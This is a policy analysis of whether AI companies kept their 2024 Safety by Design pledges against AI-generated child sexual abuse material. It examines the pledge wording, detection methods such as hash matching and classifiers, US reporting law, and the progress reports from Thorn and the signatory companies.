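# Checking whether AI companies kept their pledges against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

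## The harm, the pledges and why they make a useful test case

The Safety by Design principles for generative AI are nine promises that eleven AI companies have made so that people cannot easily use their products to sexually exploit children. Two nonprofits announced the principles on 23 April 2024: Thorn, which builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which runs a network of people concerned with technology's effects on society. Ten companies committed that spring and an eleventh followed in July. The promises are voluntary and no regulator enforces them, but the companies agreed to publish their progress, so outsiders can compare what they publish with other evidence.

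### The material

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which sets out the principles, defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Lewd pictures count even if they show no sexual act, and the age at which someone stops being a minor varies by country. AI-generated CSAM (AIG-CSAM) is such a depiction made with the help of generative AI, whether the model produced the whole picture or only added elements to an existing one.

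Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a much broader category than CSAM. It includes images, video and audio that sexualise children, as well as text used for grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them) or sexual extortion, text that advertises or requests CSAM, and text that promotes sexual interest in children. A chatbot that writes only text cannot produce CSAM as Thorn defines it, so its maker could truthfully report zero cases of CSAM even if the chatbot was producing grooming messages.

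AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does harm even though no camera recorded the scene. Many of the images depict real children, because offenders alter ordinary photographs or existing abuse images of known victims. Schoolchildren have used such images to bully classmates. The images also add to the material police must search to find children who are in danger now. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) counted more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

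Removing abuse material from training data helps, but it does not ensure that an image model cannot produce such material. Image models can combine things they learned separately. For example, a model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and when and how it happens is still an open question. Similarly, a model trained on adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children may be able to produce abusive images even if its developer removed all CSAM from the data. So a developer's statement that its training data is clean, even if true, does not establish that its model is safe. The signatories therefore promised to address the combination of adult sexual content and pictures of children in their data, as well as CSAM itself, and to test what their models can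 do.

### How companies find it

Companies have two main tools for finding CSAM, and they find different things. The older one is hash matching. The Congressional Research Service explained to members of the US Congress in *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) that it starts from images people have already identified as CSAM. Software computes an identifier, called a hash, from each image file. A company then computes the hashes of the files on its own systems and compares them with the hashes of the known images, without any employee having to look at the pictures.

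A match is strong evidence because somebody has already examined that image. At NCMEC, analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies. The method also suits this material because the same images circulate repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were unique.

Hash matching can remove known abuse images from a training dataset or stop a user from uploading one, but it cannot find an image that nobody has reviewed. It is therefore of little use for checking what a generative model produces, because a newly generated image is not on any list.

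To detect new material, companies need classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a file belongs to a category such as nudity or images of minors. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged files that belong to the category, and its recall is the share of files in the category that it flags. Suppose a dataset of one million images contains 100 abuse images, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent images. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is under 1 per cent because it has flagged about 10,000 innocent images, and someone has to review everything it flagged. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more abuse images.

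Thorn lists precision and recall among the settings each company can scale up or down for itself, so a company that reports only that it "uses classifiers" has told the public very little.

### Who receives the reports, and what the law requires

NCMEC is a private nonprofit with government funding. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, the central US channel for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Companies submit nearly all the reports, about 21.2 million in 2025 compared with 170,000 from the public. NCMEC's staff analyse the reports and make them available to police in the United States and abroad. They also maintain the hash list, which held more than 12.1 million entries at the end of 2025. By then, 78 companies had chosen to use it.

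The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does related work from Britain. It receives reports from the public and from partners, but its analysts also search for material themselves, and they assess every report by hand, according to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. So the IWF can find material that no company has noticed or chosen to report. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports that year, found that 311,610 of them contained or led to abuse material, and added 317,101 new images and videos to its own hash list.

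The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider of online services that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The fine for knowingly failing to report is now up to $850,000 for a first offence by a service with at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 for a smaller one, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk. The law does not require providers to look for CSAM, so a company can legally choose not to scan its systems and may then have nothing to report.

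The Congressional Research Service gave a constitutional reason for this gap. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private parties. When a company scans users' files on its own initiative, courts have generally treated the search as private, so prosecutors can use what it finds. If Congress required the scanning, or pressed companies hard enough to do it, a court might decide that the company was acting as an agent of the government. The search would then normally need a warrant, and without one the evidence could be excluded. As of 2022 the Supreme Court had not ruled on this question. The argument concerns users' private files, and it is much less obvious that it would prevent Congress from requiring developers to scan pictures they had collected from the open web.

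The reporting duty is also limited to providers of electronic communication and remote computing services, which may not include every AI developer. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment the nonprofit Thorn submitted to the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to ask their lawyers whether they fall into either group. If a developer does not, the promise to report CSAM found in training data goes beyond what this statute requires.

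### The pledges

Governments had tried voluntary principles before generative AI became the concern. In 2020 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published eleven principles on online child abuse, after consulting Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice, Homeland Security and International Partners Announce Launch* describes them as measures that companies "can choose to implement". The UK government's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* already treats known and new abuse material separately. Under the last principle, companies "seek to" publish meaningful data on their efforts, but the text sets no deadlines for this or any other principle.

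Thorn and All Tech Is Human brought AI companies together in a working group in July 2023. While the group was drafting its pledge, the British government and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) held an event on AI-generated abuse imagery on 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI Safety Summit. The IWF's *UK Policy work* records that the resulting statement, which had 33 signatories, was not legally binding. Most of the signatories were charities, police bodies, governments and researchers. Stability AI was the only company to sign that later joined the Thorn pledge. On disclosure, the UK government's *Joint Statement* (2023) does no more than "encourage" those involved to be open about their plans.

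The April 2024 pledge was more specific, and this time large AI developers signed it. The ten first signatories were:

- Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft
- Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI
- Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion
- Metaphysic, which makes AI visual effects
- Civitai, a website where users share image-generating models

Some accounts list nine signatories because Thorn's press release of that day left out Amazon (Thorn, 2024). *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024), published the same day, lists all ten, as does the later version of Thorn's announcement (Thorn, 2024). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined on 16 July 2024. The outsourcing company Teleperformance promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles and is not usually counted as a signatory.

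Several signatories helped write the terms. Thorn credited Anthropic, Amazon's responsible AI team, Civitai, Metaphysic and Stability AI as contributors to the paper. It also credited Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the chatbot developer Inflection, but neither is on the list of signatories.

The signatories agreed to report progress at regular intervals. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reporting every three months. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* says that Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted that schedule and that other companies agreed to report once a year.

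The White House (2024) announced a second set of promises on 12 September 2024. These address image-based sexual abuse, which includes CSAM as well as intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, to stress-test their models and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many developers train on, made only the promise about sourcing data. The first two promises closely follow the wording of the Thorn principles. The promise about nude images is not in those principles, so it applies to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not, for example, to Google or Stability AI. The announcement does not include a promise by these companies to publish their progress.

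### Why this is a favourable case

If voluntary promises by AI companies can work anywhere, they should work against CSAM. People still argue about what counts as misinformation or a dangerous capability, but the core definition of CSAM is about as settled as anything in technology policy. It is a crime defined by statute, and in the United States the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover it. The UK government has pointed out that AI-made abuse images can be realistic enough for British law to treat them as real ones. Some disputes remain at the edges, especially over CSEM, some of which may be lawful when seen out of context.

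Developers also have the practical means to check their training data for known abuse images. They can ask for a hash list that specialists have spent years building, and they can buy or borrow classifiers. No signatory argues that its products should be allowed to produce this material. Managers from Google, OpenAI and Stability AI publicly endorsed the principles at the launch.

Thorn also saw from the start that signatures alone would prove little. Rebecca Portnoff, the Thorn data scientist who led the working group, discussed enforcement in Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids* (2024). She said it was "not enough to have your moment" of commitment, and that companies had to do the work and show the public they were doing it. She hoped outside auditors would later certify companies against a standard, as they do in computer security. Until then,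 the companies' own publications were to serve as the check.

If an outsider cannot establish whether the signatories kept their word even with these advantages, there is reason to expect at least as much trouble with promises about harms that are harder to define and detect. The important examples are frontier-safety pledges, in which developers of the most capable models promise to manage severe risks such as help with building weapons. Developers made such pledges at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

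The illegality that makes this case look favourable also weakens the inference. Testing whether a model can produce AIG-CSAM may be a crime, and Thorn tells even developers to consult lawyers first. Independent researchers therefore cannot simply run the test and publish the results, as they might for many other failures. Some of the difficulty of checking this pledge may be specific to this material. Other obstacles, such as a company publishing no report or giving no figures for its classifiers, have nothing to do with criminal law and could apply to other pledges.

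## Write down what was promised and what would count as keeping it

The nine promises differ a lot in how much they require of a company, so checking them has to start with their exact wording, which exists in two versions. In its 2024 paper, Thorn wrote them as instructions to companies, such as "Detect and remove". The signatories' version, which Portnoff reproduced in the first progress report, rewords them as statements of intent, such as "We are committed to detecting and removing".

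### The nine promises

Nearly every promise contains the phrase "We are committed to", so the verb that follows is a better guide to how firm the promise is. A company either is or is not "detecting and removing" material, but it can "encourage" safety without anything changing. The table runs from the firmest promises to the loosest, though the order is a judgement because most of the promises mix firm and loose verbs.

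| Sub-principle | Firmest wording | Loosest wording or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop 1: training data | "detecting and removing" CSAM and CSEM; "reporting any confirmed CSAM" | "avoiding or mitigating" risky data; "addressing the risk" of mixing children with adult sexual content |
| Maintain 1: harmful tools | "removing from our platforms and search results" models built to make AIG-CSAM and services that nudify children | None in the common text |
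| Maintain 3: platforms | "detecting and removing" content that violates child safety | "fighting" and "combating" CSAM |
| Develop 2: stress testing | "conducting structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" | "within the bounds of law" |
| Deploy 2: hosting | "implementing mitigations before hosting" the company's own models | Hosting other people's models in a way that "minimizes" those that generate AIG-CSAM |
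| Deploy 1: products | "incorporating user reporting or feedback options" | "combating and responding to" abusive content |
| Develop 3: provenance (signals that content is AI-made) | "developing state of the art media provenance or detection solutions" | "considering incorporating watermarking", "as technically feasible" |
| Maintain 2: research | "maintaining the quality of our mitigations" | "investing in relevant research"; "seek to understand" misuse |
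| Deploy 3: developer ownership | "supporting the developer ecosystem" | "endeavor to provide" child safety information; "encourage" developers |

The provenance promise has the weakest phrase. A company that held one meeting about watermarking and decided against it would have "considered" it, and each company judges for itself what is technically feasible. But the promise also commits companies to developing provenance or detection tools, so a company whose models generate images and that has neither would still have broken it.

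"Within the bounds of law" is a more reasonable condition, because testing a model for AIG-CSAM can itself be a crime. But according to Thorn's paper, companies can test legally, so this clause alone would not excuse a company that ran no tests.

None of the nine promises has a deadline. The hosting promise comes closest, because a company must put mitigations in place before it hosts its own model, and anyone can see when a model comes out. For the other promises, a company can reply that it is still working on them. The best remedy is to date every verdict, because "not kept as of April 2025" is a fair finding even if the company acts a month later.

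### Who promised what

Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, report that some signatories committed only to the principles, while others also committed to the recommended mitigations, the 23 concrete measures in Thorn's paper. Anthropic and Invoke (2024) each published a list of the mitigations they accepted. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* contains a similar list. The announcements by Meta and OpenAI (2024) contain only principles.

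| Company | Principles | Recommended mitigations | Agreed reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Accepted by reference to Thorn's paper | 17, introduced with "We are working towards" | Yearly |
| Stability AI | All nine in full | 20, introduced with "We will" | Yearly |
| Invoke | All nine in full | 20, of which it described 9 as already done | Every three months |
| Meta | All nine, "as appropriate", one of them narrowed | None listed | Yearly |
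| OpenAI | Eight shorter items | None listed | Yearly |

The number of mitigations a company accepted is a poor guide to how much it promised. Thorn rates 16 of the 23 as "significant" and the other seven as "incremental". The six that Anthropic left out are all significant, but Thorn meant five of them for companies that deal with open models, image or video output, search engines or the hosting of other people's models. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not produce images. The sixth, assessing a model before giving people access to it, applies to companies that host their own models, and Anthropic had largely accepted it through the hosting principle.

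Stability AI left out a measure that does fit its business. Thorn recommends that developers and hosts of open models assess the models they already host, and its paper names Stability AI as an example of an open developer.

The details under a heading can also be narrower than the heading. Invoke promised to "assess models" before hosting them, but its explanation covers only models purposely designed to generate AIG-CSAM, and only when someone has given Invoke the necessary information about them. Thorn recommends assessing what a model can do. Invoke could keep its pledge while hosting an untested general-purpose model that nobody had flagged.

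Meta attached two conditions. It accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", without saying who decides what is appropriate. It also noted that the promise to remove harmful tools applies only to search engines and to public-facing providers of third-party models. Meta could argue that this promise does not cover its social networks, even though Thorn's paper recommends that social platforms also remove models built to make AIG-CSAM.

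OpenAI's list has no hosting promise and leaves out the part of the training-data promise about mixing pictures of children with adult sexual content. Instead of promising to remove harmful tools, OpenAI promised to remove newly generated AIG-CSAM from its platform.

OpenAI said that it had committed to the measures "as articulated in the Safety by Design principles" and pointed readers to Thorn's full text. Its own list looks like a summary, so it is fair to hold the company to all nine promises. Meta added conditions to the common text, and readers could see them when it signed. A checker should judge Meta by its own version and report those conditions next to the verdict.

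The nine principles are the right standard for companies that have published no list of mitigations. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the paper but did not sign the pledge, so a checker cannot accuse either of breaking it.

Reporting arrangements have loosened since 2024. Thorn (2025) moved to yearly reports for all companies "who choose to participate". Portnoff and Simpson also let companies link to a transparency report they had already published instead of answering Thorn's survey, and companies that answered could decline a gap analysis. These changes make it easier to take part, but they do not cancel the 2024 commitments, so a signatory that stopped publishing would break its pledge even if Thorn no longer insisted on a report.

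### The White House pledges

The White House pledges of September 2024 need the same close reading. Common Crawl made only the pledge about sourcing data. The pledge to remove nude images applies only when removal is appropriate for the model. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* opened by reporting that companies had pledged to remove nude images and quoted the condition only further down, so someone who read just the opening would have thought the promise much stronger than it was. A company that removed no images could say that removal was not appropriate for its models. Outsiders can check this promise only if each company first says which models it considers removal appropriate for.

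The White House stress-testing promise omits Thorn's requirement that testing be "structured, scalable and consistent", but it covers intimate images of adults as well as children. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made both promises, so if one of them tested only for child abuse material, it could keep Thorn's promise and still fall short of the White House one.

### Five questions

Once the wording is settled, a checker can ask the same five questions about each promise:

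1. **Does it apply to this company?** A company that trains no models has no training data to clean. But a checker should compare that answer with what the company has said elsewhere. In July 2024 Invoke described its precautions for "when we train models", including when it fine-tunes them (trains an existing model further). It later told Thorn that it had no training datasets to clean because it did not develop models of its own. Both statements may have been true when Invoke made them, but a checker should ask what changed.
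2. **Does a measure exist?** A policy that forbids abuse is a measure, and so is a filter that blocks it. They are not interchangeable, so the measure has to be the kind the company promised.
3. **What share of the company's products does it cover?** Microsoft (2024) committed to implementing the principles in "our generative AI technologies and products". After a promise that general, one well-protected chatbot would not be enough.
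4. **Does it work?** A filter can cover every product and still miss most of what it is supposed to catch. The evidence here would be error rates, test results or what outsiders find on the service.
5. **Who says so?** The source might be the company itself, an outside researcher, a regulator, a court, or a public document that anyone can inspect.

The fourth question is the hardest because the pledge sets no thresholds, such as how much abuse material a filter has to catch. Thorn has since worked on more precise standards. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a working group at the engineering body IEEE voted in September 2025 to send a draft recommended practice to ballot. IEEE describes the draft as a framework for developing, deploying and maintaining models. Thorn (2025) also published a safety protocol with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that December, and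 wants standards to make such measures "measurable and auditable". AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* presents the protocol as practical steps for developers, model hosts and others. These documents can help a checker ask better questions, but the signatories did not promise in 2024 to follow them, so failing to meet them does not by itself break the pledge.

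### Five verdicts

The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

- **Kept:** the promised measure exists, covers everything the promise covers and works, and someone other than the company can confirm this.
- **Partly kept:** there is good evidence of a real measure, but it leaves out some products or some part of the promise, or it works poorly.
- **Not kept:** there is good evidence that the measure is missing or that it fails at its basic purpose.
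- **Cannot be told:** the only evidence is the company's word, or there is no evidence, or the promise is too vague for evidence to settle.
- **Not applicable:** the company has no product or activity of the kind that the promise covers.

Under these definitions, a company's statement about itself counts for more when it is unflattering, because companies have a reason to exaggerate their successes and little reason to invent failures. When Metaphysic told Thorn in 2024 that it had not yet built consistent stress testing into its development process, a checker could reasonably believe it. If Metaphysic had said its testing was excellent, the verdict would have been "cannot be told" until someone else had checked it.

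A verdict of "cannot be told" is not an accusation, though it could seem unfair to companies whose safeguards are internal by nature. A developer cannot publish its training data for everyone to inspect, least of all to prove that the data contains no abuse images, but it can change the verdict by letting an outsider look. Thorn's paper mentions third-party audits only as a "further opportunity", not as one of its 23 recommended mitigations, so no signatory promised an audit by accepting its list.

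Thorn used four categories in its first report: "not applicable", "not started", "some progress" and "no current gaps observed". None of these covered cases where Thorn could not tell. Thorn chose among them based on the companies' own answers, which it said it had not checked. If a company described a complete set of safeguards, Thorn recorded no gap, whether or not the safeguards worked.

Counting Thorn's labels can also be misleading. Its summary marks the training-data promise as "not applicable" to Civitai, which said that it trained no models. But in the detailed text, Thorn wrote that it saw no gap between what Civitai had promised and what it had done. Anyone who counted the "no gap" entries in the text would record Civitai as having kept a promise that didn't apply to it.

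### Whether silence counts as failure

A company may say nothing about one of its promises. There is a good argument for treating this silence as failure. The company holds the evidence and agreed to publish its progress, so not publishing should count against it. If checkers ignore the gaps, companies can improve their record by saying less. Suppose a company has kept three promises and broken one, and nothing is known about the other five. If a checker leaves out the five unknowns, the company has kept three out of four, or 75 per cent. If the company then admits to breaking one of the five, its score falls to 60 per cent.

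But silence does not show that a company did nothing. Portnoff and Simpson acknowledge that companies have confidentiality constraints and different amounts of staff time for reporting. Publishing some details of how a filter works could help people evade it. A checker who records "not kept" whenever a company is silent will sometimes accuse a company that kept its pledge.

The companies promised both to act and to publish their progress. If a company says nothing about stress testing, the verdict on whether it tested is "cannot be told", but a checker can still judge from the public record whether it kept its promise to publish. A company that published nothing did not keep that promise. One that published a report but skipped several of the principles partly kept it, although the company could reply that it never agreed to cover each principle separately.

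Any overall score should then be a range. The company in the example has kept between three and eight of its nine promises, or 33 to 89 per cent. A range that wide is not very informative about the company's conduct, but it shows how little the company has disclosed.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it did not do what it promised when the promised thing would be public. For example, signatories said they would "endeavor to provide" information about their models, including a section on child safety. Anyone can see if a released model's documentation lacks that section. The same is true of a button for reporting abusive content or a published rule against it.

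### A worked example: training data

The training-data promise contains several commitments, and a company can keep some of them while breaking others. It becomes much easier to check as five questions:

1. **Which of the company's models does the promise cover?** The promise to keep abuse material out of training data applies to any generative model. The part about mixing pictures of children with adult sexual content applies only to data for models that generate images, video or audio.
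2. **Which sources of data does the company refuse, and why?** Thorn recommends excluding sources that experts have identified as risky, and documenting the procedure. A company could publish its criteria without publishing the data.
3. **How much of the data did it scan, and with what tools?** A good answer would cover both hash matching for known images and classifiers for new ones, with error rates. It would also cover data collected before the company signed, because Thorn recommends scanning that too "where possible". A general filter for adult content is not a full answer. Thorn warned in 2025 that such filters can miss signs specific to child abuse material.
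4. **What did it find, and to whom did it report it?** A company that found nothing may have had clean data or a poor scanner. The number is hard to interpret without the answer to the previous question.
5. **What did it do about pictures of children alongside adult sexual content?** It might have removed one or the other, or kept them in separate datasets.

The principle behind the fifth question is broader than Thorn's matching mitigation. That mitigation, which is to separate the two kinds of content, is mainly for open-source models and requires only "best efforts". The principle has no exception for closed models, so a company that develops them could follow every mitigation Thorn meant for it and still not do what the principle requires.

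Suppose a developer of image models says only that it filters all its training data for CSAM. It has claimed a measure and full coverage, but it has not disclosed its data sources, the filter's error rates, its reports to the authorities or how it handles adult content, and nobody else has confirmed any of its claims. The verdict is "cannot be told". If an independent auditor then confirmed that the filter worked well, but the developer admitted that it still trained on adult sexual content together with pictures of children and had done nothing about the risk, the verdict would be "partly kept". To reach "kept", the developer would need good answers to all five questions and outside confirmation of the important ones.

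Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, so a checker should ask which available models the company trained before it started filtering.

### A promise that almost any conduct satisfies

Some promises are too vague to be made checkable. Under the research promise, companies are "committed to investing in relevant research and technology development" on the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse. The promise sets no minimum amount and does not require companies to share or publish the results. Any company that maintains a safety filter could count its engineers' time as an investment.

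For the first progress report, for example, Thorn asked Civitai and Metaphysic how much they had invested, and both said the figures would be available for the next report. Thorn still recorded "no current gaps observed" for both. That was a fair reading of the promise, since both companies had described some relevant work and the promise requires no particular amount. Invoke later gave Thorn a figure, $224,000, so companies can quantify their investment. But nobody can say whether $224,000 is enough, because the promise sets no standard for the amount.

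A checker could mark this part of the promise as kept for nearly every signatory, but readers would learn almost nothing from that, and it would raise every company's score by the same amount. It is better to list it separately and leave it out of the total. The rest of the research promise should still count toward the total. Companies also committed to "maintaining the quality of our mitigations", which a company can clearly fail to do, for example by releasing a new model on which its old safeguards no longer work.

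A more useful research promise would name a sum, a date and a result that outsiders could see, such as a detection tool that other companies can use. One of Thorn's 23 mitigations goes some way towards this by specifying research into tools that protect people's pictures from manipulation by AI. Anthropic included this mitigation in its list, but Stability AI and Invoke did not.

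## Read the companies' reports on themselves

Thorn has published four progress reports on the pledge, which consist mostly of what the companies told it. The first three, from July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025, cover only the companies that had agreed to report every three months. Civitai and Metaphysic appear in all three, and Invoke appears from the October report onward. The fourth, published in October 2025, covers April 2024 to April 2025 and is the first to include all eleven signatories.

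These reports are a sensible place to start because the companies know things about their own systems that outsiders don't. The companies also admit some failures in the reports, and those admissions are the most useful part for checking the pledges.

### How Thorn collected the answers

Thorn sent each company a survey asking what it had done to keep each commitment and what figures it could give, and sometimes followed up with an interview. Thorn then compared the answers with the commitments, without checking whether the answers were true, and listed what was missing under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

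Surveys can produce errors even on simple facts. The July 2024 report originally described how Civitai checked the pictures that users fed into its hosted image models. Civitai later explained that those models did not accept pictures, which anyone who had tried the product could have discovered. Portnoff then moved the passage to another part of the report.

For the annual report, companies could link to a report of their own instead of answering the survey. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, for example, covers the right twelve months and the company's video, image, 3D and audio models. But Thorn published only the link, so readers have to match the contents to the nine promises themselves. The annual report also lacks Portnoff's table grading each company on each promise, which makes it harder to compare with the earlier reports.

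There seems to be no report yet for the year to April 2026. Thorn's page of progress reports listed none on 27 August 2026, and searches on 6 December 2026 found none. On the previous year's schedule, it would have come out in October. Some companies may have published their own accounts since. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announces a new tool for detecting CSAM and practical resources for developers. Stability AI promised yearly reports from 2025 onwards, so one is due for 2026 whether or not Thorn collects it.

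Invoke and Civitai had agreed to report every three months. On that schedule, five more reports would have been due between April 2025 and August 2026, but Thorn's page lists none of them. Blaming the companies for all five would be harsh, because Thorn moved everyone to yearly reports.

### Who let Thorn list their gaps

The eleven companies disclosed very different amounts in the annual report:

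| Companies | What the annual report contains | Unimplemented items listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | A link to the company's own report | No list |
| Anthropic, Google | Survey answers and a link | No list |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey answers | No list |
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic | Survey answers and a gap analysis | 8, 6 and 3 |
| Mistral AI | Survey answers and a gap analysis of seven promises | 9 |

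Eight of the eleven companies answered the survey, and only four have a gap analysis. Three of those four were already reporting every three months. The fourth, Mistral AI, is the only one of the eight companies that report yearly to have a published list of gaps. Meta and OpenAI answered the survey entirely in words, without counts of prompts blocked, images detected or reports sent to NCMEC.

The four lists contain 26 items if each bullet point under "Not Yet Implemented" counts as one:

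| Promise | Civitai | Invoke | Metaphysic | Mistral AI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | No analysis | 0 |
| Stress testing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Provenance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Products | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Hosting | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Developer ownership | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | No analysis | 1 |
| Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
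| Platforms | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **3** | **9** | **26** |

The total depends on how Thorn divided up the problems. Metaphysic did not test whether its models could produce abuse material, and Thorn lists this twice, under stress testing and under hosting. Thorn also lists twice, under products and under platforms, that Invoke did not scan uploaded files for CSAM. Counting each of these once brings the total to 24. The items also differ greatly in importance. Civitai's failure to assess new models before hosting them is one item, and so is its failure to show a warning when someone searches its site for abusive material.

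### Why the most open companies look worst

Ranking the signatories by the number of listed gaps would put Mistral AI last and seven companies joint first, though three of those seven did not answer the survey. Thorn listed gaps only for companies that had agreed to the analysis, so a company could avoid having any listed by declining.

For example, Metaphysic and Mistral AI both rely on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, for their provenance promise. Thorn listed a gap for each because neither had assessed how well C2PA withstands deliberate misuse, such as someone stripping the record out of the file. OpenAI told Thorn that it also attaches C2PA records to everything it generates, that it had internal tools for recognising its own images, and that it was still working on the problem of misuse. Those tools might have satisfied Thorn, but there is no published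 analysis of OpenAI's answers, so OpenAI has no listed gap.

The same thing happened with developer ownership. Civitai and Mistral AI each have a gap here because their model documentation lacks a child safety section. OpenAI's whole answer on this promise was that it encourages developer ownership through "close collaboration and communication with its product team", which doesn't address the documentation. OpenAI may well do more, since elsewhere in the survey it pointed to published figures for a classifier that detects minors in images. A gap analysis would have given OpenAI a reason to report anything else it does.

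In its summary of the year, Thorn also criticised the industry as a whole without naming companies, writing that it was "not yet seeing meaningful mitigations" against the misuse of AI agents and code-writing tools. Only Mistral AI has this failing listed under its own name, where it accounts for two of the nine items.

The four companies with lists of gaps may be further behind than some of the others. Google, for instance, described much more extensive stress testing than Metaphysic did. A missing list isn't evidence that a company is hiding something, and the right verdict on most of that company's promises is "cannot be told". But if journalists or governments treat a list as a bad mark and ignore the companies without one, any company would be sensible to decline the analysis next time. It is fairer to use the lists to track each company over time, and to give companies credit for agreeing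 to them.

### Invoke's rising count

Invoke's record shows how misleading a running total can be. In each report it gave the number of prompts seeking abusive material that it had detected since it joined in July 2024, along with its spending on protective tools. Subtracting each total from the next gives the figures for each period:

| Report | Prompts since joining | New prompts | Spending since joining | New spending |
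| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 73 | 73 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | 2,822 | 2,749 | $224,000 | $124,000 |
| Annual, to April 2025 | 3,302 | 480 | $244,000 | $20,000 |

The total kept rising, but the number of new prompts fell by more than 80 per cent in the last period, to 480. In a footnote to its annual report, Invoke described this as a significant drop compared with previous quarters, but that is true only of the quarter just before. The 480 new prompts were still more than six times the 73 in Invoke's first report.

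The jump to 2,822 may have causes other than a surge in abuse. Between the first two reports, Invoke replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. The new tool may have caught prompts that the old one missed, or it may have raised more false alarms, since Invoke told Portnoff that it errs on that side. The number of users may also have grown.

Invoke could probably have settled part of this, because it ran the two systems in parallel before switching and should know how many prompts each one flagged over the same days. If the new system flagged thirty times as many, most of the rise came from better detection or more false alarms. If both flagged about the same number, users were probably making more abusive requests. Readers would have learned more from those two counts than from the running total.

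Invoke also said it had not found a case in which its system missed an abusive prompt. This is weak evidence, because Invoke did not scan the pictures its service produced, which would have been the most obvious way to notice a miss. Its users had not reported any problematic models either, but in October 2024 Portnoff noted that Invoke gave customers of its hosted service no guidance on where to report them. Invoke had published guidance by January, and the annual report still listed no reports from users.

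That guidance is also the only missing item that Invoke later added. The company reported seven unimplemented items in October 2024, six in January 2025 and the same six in the annual report. Its own admissions therefore rule out a verdict of "kept" on the products promise, however good its prompt monitoring was.

### Metaphysic's postponed tests

Metaphysic told Thorn in July 2024 that it had put data curation ahead of stress testing and would start testing consistently in early 2025. In October it reported that it had made no progress because it was in a funding process and had put its resources elsewhere. By then it had run two trial exercises. In January 2025 it again had nothing to add.

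The annual report still lists stress testing as missing. It repeats that Metaphysic intends to begin "in early 2025", which had passed months before Thorn published the report. Either Metaphysic missed its deadline or nobody updated the passage. The verdict on this promise is "not kept" as of April 2025, because two trial runs are not the "consistent" testing that Metaphysic promised.

Two smaller changes are easy to miss without reading the reports side by side. The first three reports credit Metaphysic with "model assessment", but the annual report specifies that this assessment was not specific to CSAM or CSEM, so it was a poor substitute for the missing tests. Metaphysic also never gave the research spending figure it promised in July 2024. In October it said it could not disclose the figure, and the annual report omits the item.

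Metaphysic's failure to test probably did less harm than the same failure would at a company with a public image generator. Metaphysic said that only its employees could use its models and that people reviewed everything the models produced for film studios. But it closed none of its three gaps during the year.

### What the other figures leave out

Most figures in the four reports count what a company blocked, found or reported. The number of prompts a filter blocks is roughly the number of abusive prompts multiplied by the share the filter catches, plus false alarms. That number can rise either because abuse increases or because the filter improves.

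Suppose users send 10,000 abusive prompts in one quarter and the filter catches 20 per cent of them, or 2,000. In the next quarter they send 5,000, and a better filter catches 60 per cent, or 3,000. The published count of caught prompts has risen by half, even though users sent half as many abusive prompts and the number that got through fell from 8,000 to 2,000.

A rate helps with part of this problem because it accounts for growth in use. In January 2025 Civitai told Portnoff that the 252,511 prompts it had flagged were 0.027 per cent of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. The annual report gives a higher count, 338,292, but no rate, so readers cannot tell whether flagged prompts had become a larger share of requests or people were using Civitai more.

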